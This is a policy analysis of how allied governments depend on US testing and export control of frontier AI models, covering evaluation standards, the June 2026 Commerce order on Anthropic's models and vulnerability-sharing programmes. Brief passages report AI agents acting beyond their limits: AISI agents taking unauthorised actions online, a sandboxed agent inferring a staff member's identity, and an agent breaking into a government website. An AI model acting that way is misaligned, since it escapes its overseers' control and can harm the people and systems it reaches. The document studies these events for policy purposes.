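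A test with safeguards switched off measures what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its safeguards, while a test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get from it. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers disabled the safeguards on the American models but not on Kimi K3, whose safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks. Both kinds of result are useful, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the danger to the public.

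Model versions also differ, because a developer may go on adjusting a model until the day of release. An institute that tests a copy from three weeks before release may be testing a version that customers never use. If US agencies and AISI get copies from different stages of development, neither can assume that the other's findings apply to its own copy.

Finally, governments deliberately test for different risks because they fear different things. The order behind the US framework sets a benchmark only for cyber capability, while AISI's published work also covers fraud, sexual abuse imagery, biological tools and the advice that chatbots give to voters. Even AISI's cyber ranges reflect British judgements about risk. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute stopped relying on adapted public hacking puzzles and built its own networks to suit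 its models of how harm might occur. Language is another reason for national tests. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Swahili, and a US agency has little reason to check.

Some of these differences are accidental, and a good written record would reveal them. Others reflect a choice about which dangers matter, so an ally could read every US result and still find nothing about the danger that worries it most.

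### The international network and repeatable tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has been working on this problem. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator after a meeting in San Diego.

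In July 2025, the network ran a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI presents the test mainly as an effort to improve the methods. Members have since agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should report their methods and choices in enough detail for others to replicate the results, and should check quality, for example by analysing transcripts. This standard for repeatability does not measure how often members' results actually agree. Members had not settled how flexible a common report template should be, or which information to withhold.

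The network finished its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that, to make evaluations comparable, testers should pay attention to the settings used to generate a model's answers, the criteria for scoring them and the logs. In a separate article, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should state their purpose and method clearly but withhold dangerous details, such as data sets on weapons or ways around safeguards. This is close to the compromise of making the procedure public and keeping the test classified.

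The guidance covers less than an ally would need. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) deals with automated evaluation of language models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that such tests score individual items without direct human judgement, often using another language model. NAAIMES members intend to focus on agents next. A model attacking a network works as an agent, through thousands of linked actions, so the agreed methods are least developed for the hardest cyber tests.

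The United States takes part in this work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* sets out the members' agreed practices, and the July guidance builds on a NIST document. But the NSA, which runs the framework's benchmark, is not a member. That benchmark is the most important test, and it remains classified, so allies cannot tell whether it follows the public rules for comparable tests that American scientists are helping to write.

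### The July incident

The best argument against adding testers is that AISI's own agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July. AISI had a smaller warning in the spring when, despite its precautions, an agent in a sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted software) identified the institute by name and inferred a staff member's identity.

Every institute that tests powerful agents has to contain them, and most allies have less money and experience than Britain. This is a strong argument for letting one country test for everybody.

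Even if testing were limited to one country, that country need not be the United States, and the others could still contribute. Britain's AISI published an update on its new security measures on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. A configuration error in its Zero Energy test shows that mistakes still happen, but AISI ran the test with the internet off, so the error could not affect anyone outside. Allies could also limit the number of testing sites without giving up their own tests. A Dutch or Australian team might run its tasks at a secure facility in Britain or the United States, so that the model never moved. AISI already has an agreement with Australia's institute to work together on evaluation practice and share findings, and it issued a joint statement on AI security with Germany in June.

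### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have recognised one another's work for decades. The regulator in the manufacturer's country certifies a new design, and other regulators validate the certificate without repeating all of the work. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which this went wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, validated it the same month. Under an agreement with the United States, EASA examined selected features and accepted the FAA's findings on most of the rest.

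Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that the certification documents contained no evaluation of the software as a complete system. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's judgement, and so on assessments by Boeing that they had not seen.

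After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and would review the flight controls more widely than the changes required. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again that November, and EASA did so in January 2021. The procedures from EASA and Canada's regulator also let pilots silence a false stall warning, which the American procedure did not.

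EASA checked one critical area itself and continued to accept American work elsewhere, instead of certifying the whole aircraft again. This added ten weeks. For AI, this suggests that an ally could accept most US results and test for a few dangerous capabilities itself.

A second test can also fail, as it did in this case. EASA reviewed the MAX before the crashes and missed the danger because it chose what to examine partly based on what the Americans told it. An allied institute would repeat that mistake if it let US officials decide which parts of a model deserved attention.

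Allied governments are in a weaker position with AI than EASA was with Boeing. EASA could keep the MAX out of European airspace, and Boeing could not sell aircraft to European airlines without EASA's approval. AISI cannot stop a release or even demand a copy of the model. Aircraft certification rules are also public, and the agreement between the regulators gave EASA a way to get the design data. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. An AI recognition agreement would therefore have to specify which changes to a model require a new test.

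### Conditions for mutual recognition

Rasser puts a mutual recognition agreement in the last step of his plan. The British dispute, the disagreements between testers and the history of the MAX suggest what such an agreement would have to contain.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared record of each test, with the model version, tools, token limit and safeguards | Nobody can tell why two results differ | Network guidance covers part of this; the US benchmark is classified |
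| Enough access to rerun a sample of tests | A setup error passes from one government to the next | Britain has voluntary access, which Washington has already interrupted |
| Results within a fixed time, including incidents and failed tests | Governments rely on findings that are incomplete or out of date | US officials share assessments as they see fit |
| Testers who can report bad news | Politics or commerce shapes the findings | CAISI staff informally report to a White House office; AISI sits inside a ministry |
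| A right to run national tests | Nobody checks the risks that concern only one country | No general right exists |
| Rules for retesting and for suspending recognition | An old approval covers a changed model | No agreement exists |

Rerunning a sample of the tests takes relatively little work. Suppose CAISI ran 100 tasks on a model and a setup fault spoiled ten of them. If AISI repeated 20 tasks chosen at random, it would have about a 90% chance of including at least one spoiled task. It could then ask for the rest of the record. An institute with a tenth of AISI's staff could do the same during the last part of the American review, so the US government would not have to wait for it.

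The calculation assumes that the second institute would notice the fault, which is less likely if both use the same tools. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in it would mislead all its users. If two testers each miss a dangerous capability 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each tester's misses come from a flaw in their shared software, both miss it about 11% of the time. The network should therefore agree on how to report tests and on a core set of shared tasks, while each institute keeps some private tasks and tools.

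The condition about bad news is awkward for both governments. The Associated Press reported that some critics worried the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry, while others thought closer ties might bring the centre more money. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want American investment and models. A recognition agreement could require each side to let the other inspect its methods and records, as aviation regulators do.

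US officials would object most to the shared record, because a full record would reveal which attacks the classified benchmark contains. Britain and the other Five Eyes partners could read the full record under existing secrecy rules. For Japan, France or Kenya, US officials could run a second set of tests that they were willing to share and leave the classified benchmark out of the agreement. Those governments would then recognise the disclosed tests, but would still have to take the NSA's judgement on trust.

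Allied institutes could most easily start by testing models that Washington does not control. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it and before the open weights were due. They did not need any American company's agreement. Other members of the network could have repeated the public part of that assessment, since the exploit benchmark is open to anyone. To test closed American models, they would need the developer's permission, and in September two developers reportedly had to consider what ONCD wanted before giving it.

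## Whether allies can rely on continued access to US models

Britain's dispute in September concerned models that were not yet on sale. The US Commerce Department had gone further in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models already on sale. That ban is the best evidence so far of how secure an ally's access is.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, the United States and Britain reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

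Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, and Rasser describes the day that followed as a scramble. An official quoted by Transformer said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

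Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

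Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept running.

The Trump administration and Anthropic never agreed on how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It says eight other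 models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic stood to gain from that result. But *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading. If the officials were right, the order kept Fable 5 from allied defenders while attackers could do the same work with other models.

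Washington relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at a listed American power company, but not at a power company in France. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had remained offline, returned to users worldwide the next day.

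Foreign institutions had to wait longer for the stronger model, Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad. Ending the licence requirement therefore did not by itself restore foreign partners' access. The EU's ENISA lost access and later regained it. In September, Anthropic also limited a new model, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations.

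Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also rejects more coding requests that are harmless. It promised US officials earlier access to important models, computing power for government tests, and advance copies of its reports on attackers. It announced no similar promises to allied governments, though their users had lost the same service. A weakness in the old safeguards had prompted the order, but Anthropic says the government's own testers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

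### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The US Commerce Department usually imposes export controls through published rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued public restrictions. Commerce had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

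Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick cited that risk and named China and Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for all countries.

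Both powers apply to exports, so the order depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. A company exports software when it sends it abroad, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. When a doctor in Lyon types a question into Fable 5, the question goes to a server and an answer comes back, but she never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

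Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this exchange a release. There are several reasons to agree:

- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as no export, and the opinions are still on its website.
- In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that merely potential access to a technology does not release it.
- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.
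- The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend BIS's authority to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

Commerce could reply in two main ways. One is to argue that access lets a user obtain part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The rule on object code counts against the argument, because it exempts software from which an engineer could extract technology in a similarly laborious way.

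The other reply is that a model's answers are the export. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and step-by-step instructions for an attack on a network might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking a foreigner's question about tax law only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

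Export-control law is far better suited to restricting access to a model's weights than to restricting conversations with the model. But a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, not customers in Lyon or Ottawa. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration has also declined to enforce a control on exporting models that it inherited from President Biden.

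In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade it to restore access. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global (2026)).

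Commerce would probably have struggled to defend the order as it applied to ordinary foreign users. Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible, though he also doubts that it covers remote use. Allies can take limited comfort from these legal doubts, because Anthropic obeyed within hours, before any court could have ruled.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute and that a model's answers are informational materials, which a separate law on emergency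 economic powers protects from government control.

Legion dropped its suit after Commerce withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). No judge decided whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could send the same letter again with the same arguments.

A different case shows that courts will sometimes rule against the government in this area, but can take months to do so. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. About half a year later, in late August, a judge in California found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling does not cover the export order, which rested on a different statute and a different department's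 decision. An order that lasts 18 days will normally be over before a judge can rule on its merits, and if officials withdraw an order whenever they think they might lose in court, the law may stay unsettled for years.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* uses milder wording, saying that the company limited the preview at the government's request to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". ONCD's withheld emails fit Axios' account better, because the government itself describes the partners named in them as cleared.

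CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government lifted its limits, and OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would release the models to the public two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The preview had gone to a group of US companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. OpenAI began extending it to other countries only around the time of the July announcement, Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports.

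The 13-day delay was short, and allied users kept the access they already had. The case is important because officials obtained the delay by asking for it. No export-control letter to OpenAI has been reported, so there was apparently no order for a customer to challenge. OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from users and defenders.

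### Whether the voluntary framework works as a licence

The framework is hard to call a licence because Section 3(c) of the June order, as published in the Federal Register, disclaims any licensing requirement. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), took this as a sign that the administration still preferred voluntary cooperation to regulation. A developer can stay out of the framework without breaking any of its rules.

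The best evidence on the other side is Kessler's answer in July to a Democratic member who asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, he said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any company thinking of bypassing the order's process now knows about them. Kessler, who runs export controls, thus linked the voluntary process to a compulsory power. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) had already warned that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer not to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had called the order "voluntary in form" in June.

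| What a licensing law usually provides | The June order | Practice in June and July |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to get permission | None, and Section 3(c) disclaims one | OpenAI limited its release until officials agreed |
| A penalty for going without it | None | Possible export controls, as Kessler told Congress |
| Known criteria | A classified benchmark | None published |
| A time limit | Up to 30 days of government access | None announced |
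| Protection for a developer that passes | None | None; Fable 5 went offline after a US review |
| A right of appeal | None | Lawsuits, with no ruling on the export order |

The word "licence" therefore captures the burden on developers but overstates what they get in return. Anthropic had been through a government review, but three days later it had nothing like a driver's licence that it could show as proof of permission. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it.

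This evidence warrants caution. Both episodes took place before officials finished the framework on 31 July, and OpenAI described its restricted preview as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. Commerce may also have acted because of its poor relations with Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the order. If poor relations were the cause, the June episode is weaker evidence of the risk to customers of OpenAI or Google. An ally would then have to judge how each American company gets on with the White House, which is even harder to predict than a policy.

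The claim is right about Washington's leverage over developers in June and July, and Kessler's testimony makes it likely that they still feel it. It is unknown whether officials would act against a company that ignored the finished framework. The closest precedent is Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5, which was quickly followed by the export order.

These limits rest on practice, which makes them harder for an ally to plan around than a published licensing rule. With a published rule, a ministry can see which models are covered, ask for an exemption before it signs a contract, and notice when the rule changes. Under the present arrangement, it learns of a restriction when its software stops working. The disclaimer in Section 3(c) gives no protection because the power that Commerce used lies outside the order. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that Commerce could remedy this without a new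 law by describing the technical features that worry it and publishing a control on models that have them, in a category it keeps for items it has not yet classified.

### Promises that Washington cannot easily make binding

US officials want allies to adopt American AI, partly so that those allies don't buy Chinese AI, but they also want to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If a Dutch ministry is choosing a supplier this year, US officials have a reason to promise reliable access so that it picks an American model. If someone finds a serious flaw next year, after the ministry has rebuilt its systems around the model, those officials will have a reason to break the promise. The ministry can foresee this when choosing, so it may turn down the American model even though both sides would have been better off with a promise they could trust. Economists call this a commitment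 problem, and it arises even if everyone is honest at the start.

William Reinsch, who ran US export controls in the 1990s, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls lead buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and lead other countries to develop substitutes. He lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption among the industries where this has happened. He is equally critical of those who would sell American technology everywhere, since some of it would reach China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

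The United States can control access to frontier models more effectively than it could control access to encryption. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, but the software spread around the world anyway and the rules mainly hurt American companies. Solicitors Journal (2026) points out that a developer can cut off a hosted model but not a copied program, and that frontier models need hardware on the scale of a data centre. Allies therefore face a greater risk than they did with encryption, for as long as open models lag behind.

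Private contracts don't solve the problem either. According to the same article, AI suppliers' standard terms often excuse them from providing the service because of a government order, while the customer usually still has to pay. A large customer might negotiate notice or the right to leave without a penalty, but no supplier can promise to disobey US law.

Washington has one incentive to keep its word, which is to avoid the damage to American companies that Macron warned of. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that the government wanted a quick settlement for much the same reason. The incentive weakens if officials believe they face an emergency. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that all software has flaws that need patching and asks whether the government may use a kill switch every time one is found.

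### An example with invented figures

The following numbers are invented and show only how the choice works. An American model is worth 10 a year to an ally. A cut-off costs the ally 30, which includes disrupted services and the rush to replace the model, and there is at most one cut-off a year. A secure alternative that no foreign government can switch off is worth 7. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, the American model is worth 10 − 30*p* on average. It beats the alternative when

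10 − 30*p* > 7, or *p* < 0.1.

The ally should choose the American model only if it expects to be cut off less than once every ten years. The acceptable frequency is higher if the American model is better and lower if a cut-off would do more damage.

The ally could also pay 1 a year to keep a fallback ready alongside the American model. Suppose this reduces the cost of a cut-off from 30 to 8.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | American model alone | American model with fallback | Secure alternative |
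|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.4 | 8.8 | 7 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 8.2 | 7 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 6.6 | 7 |

With these figures, the fallback is the best choice if the yearly chance is between about 4.5% and 25%. This supports the mixed strategy that many advocates of independence favour. But an ally still needs a rough estimate of that chance to decide how much to spend.

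### Why secret rules make the chance hard to estimate

Based on past cut-offs alone, any of the three options in the table could be the best choice. There has been one worldwide cut-off in a year of observation. If cut-offs happen at a steady average rate, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of at least one in a given year runs from about 2.5% to over 99%.

Rules would narrow the range because they define what leads to a cut-off. For example, outsiders might report two new ways around a model's safeguards each year. Under a strict rule, officials may act only if a bypass gives attackers something that no other public model offers, and one report in 50 meets that test. The yearly chance of a cut-off is then 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and the American model is worth 8.8. Under a loose rule, officials act whenever they are worried, which happens with one report in five. The chance rises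 to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and the American model's value is negative. The ally should therefore choose the American model under the strict rule but not under the loose one, even though the models and their flaws are the same.

An ally that cannot see the rule has to estimate its risk by averaging over the possible rules. If it thinks the strict and loose rules are equally likely, it estimates about a 20% chance of losing access and turns down an unsupported American model. If the real rule is strict, Washington loses a customer it would have won by publishing the rule. Allies may also suspect that the US would already have published its rules if they were reassuring.

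Publishing the August framework might not be enough for allies to estimate the risk of losing access to US models. As far as outsiders know, its seven pages cover review before release, whereas Commerce used a separate power to withdraw models that were already on sale. Allies would also need Commerce's answers to the questions that the four members of Congress asked in June, especially about what evidence justifies an order and what ends one. Even full disclosure would leave some uncertainty, since officials can change a rule or make an exception.

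### The reply that access came back within 18 days

The best counterargument is that the cut-off was short and Washington did not aim it at allies. In the example, losing a model worth 10 a year for 18 days amounts to a loss of about 0.5, far less than 30. If the ally's total loss from a cut-off were only 3, the American model would be at least as good as the alternative even with one cut-off a year. This is probably the right view of the June cut-off for a ministry that uses AI to summarise documents. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it.

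The reply is weaker for urgent work. Restoring access on the nineteenth day doesn't help a hospital that was attacked on the second. Nobody could know in advance that the cut-off would last 18 days, because Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". A team will wait out a weekend's interruption, but if it fears a permanent loss, it will start replacing the model at once and bear most of the expense even if access soon returns. A later cut-off might also remove a model that customers had spent a year building into their systems.

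Christakis makes the most careful case that the June export controls were not a "kill switch" against Europe. According to the reporting he cites, officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. They had no obvious legal power to order that, so they used export control, which applies to foreigners. He concludes that officials treated foreigners differently because of the legal tool they used, not because they wanted to single out allies. He also criticises the lack of notice to allies and accepts that allies do depend on US models.

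His account of the motive is persuasive, but that motive may be weaker next time. In June, American customers lost the models too, only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners, and this gave Washington a strong reason to settle quickly. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. If developers learn to sort their users this way, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and much of the domestic pressure to end it would disappear. The exemptions of 26 June followed that pattern on a small scale, since American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

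Washington could also use exemptions like these to reassure allies without giving up its power to act. Lutnick's annex listed organisations that could keep using a controlled model. Commerce could agree on a similar list in advance with allied hospitals, network defenders and testing institutes, and exempt them from any future order unless it had evidence against a particular one. It could promise everyone else a short period of notice. If these terms reduced the harm from a cut-off in the example from 30 to 12, the ally could accept a 25% yearly chance of a cut-off instead of 10%. Such a promise would also be easier to keep than a promise never to cut anyone off, because officials could honour it during an emergency.

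## Whether allies learn of dangers in time to protect themselves

An agreed list of exempt hospitals and network defenders would protect an ally's access to a model during a dispute. But the ally would also need that access before attackers had a similarly capable model, and prompt notice when an American model had broken into one of the ally's systems. In 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about five months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Australia learned 84 days after the fact that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

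### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April so that defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. Partners use the model to find flaws in their own code, then verify and fix them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

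Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094, or about 62%, were high or critical. If the same share of the rest is confirmed, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in software used around the world.

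Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic says the usual repair period was still in its early stages and that its count had probably missed some patches. But it also says maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. An ally that joined the project earlier would have found more flaws but added to the maintainers' backlog, unless it also paid engineers to write patches.

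Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI was the only organisation outside the United States among the first 40 or so with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic chose organisations whose failure could do the most damage, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a software supplier with customers worldwide ranks above a small country's health ministry.

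### How a foreign operator gets the fix

When Mozilla repairs Firefox, users in Lisbon get the same update as users in Chicago. Allied users of American software therefore benefit from Glasswing without having access to Mythos, but only after the supplier has written the patch and they have installed it.

By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in a hospital records system and the maker patches it in 14 days, the average Anthropic gives for serious flaws found by Mythos. The details then become public on about day 59. A hospital in Ghent that installs updates within 30 days has the patch by day 44. One that takes 90 days remains exposed until day 104, and for the last 45 days anyone can read how the attack works. A skilled attacker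 could start earlier by working backwards from the patch, and models like Mythos make that quicker and cheaper.

None of this helps with software a government has written for its own use. If Belgium's land registry runs on its own code, no American partner has a reason to scan it. Belgium could still start with publicly available commercial models. Anthropic says customers used one of these, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Belgium would probably need a model like Mythos for the most sophisticated flaws.

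The US government has its own channel for flaws, the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. Section 2(d), in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, and the White House launched it on 14 July, about twelve days late. A flaw passes through it roughly as follows:

1. An AI developer, company or agency submits a report.
2. GOLD EAGLE checks the report and removes duplicates.
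3. If the report meets CISA's disclosure standards, it opens a case in VINCE, the platform through which CISA coordinates disclosure, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains.
4. The maker writes a patch. GOLD EAGLE can help set priorities, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a coordination mechanism that does not direct companies to fix flaws.

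A German company whose product has a flaw should hear about it through GOLD EAGLE, because only the maker can repair the product. A Dutch water company that uses the product is in a weaker position. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists software suppliers, system operators, US federal agencies and critical infrastructure among those meant to get confirmed information faster. But *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House described the participants at launch as open-source partners and "American critical infrastructure companies". If GOLD EAGLE warns operators before a patch exists, an American utility could disconnect a vulnerable server while the Dutch company kept running one. The published descriptions do not make clear whether it gives such early warnings, and they neither include nor exclude allied cyber agencies.

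Allies may not be missing much yet. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government had oversold GOLD EAGLE, although it could help organisations decide what to patch first. If it becomes useful, CISA could add allied cyber agencies as recipients without giving them access to any model.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

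Anthropic previewed Mythos in early April without giving any EU body access. After weeks of talks with the European Commission, the company offered ENISA access at a meeting in San Francisco in late May. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the offer on 1 June. According to Info.sk, the two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

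The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5 on 12 June, before Anthropic and the EU had agreed on access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut ENISA off, while Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept the preview version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes an offer still under negotiation, so ENISA probably lost the prospect of access rather than a working account.

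Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations nine days earlier, and Regnier said ENISA would not get that version.

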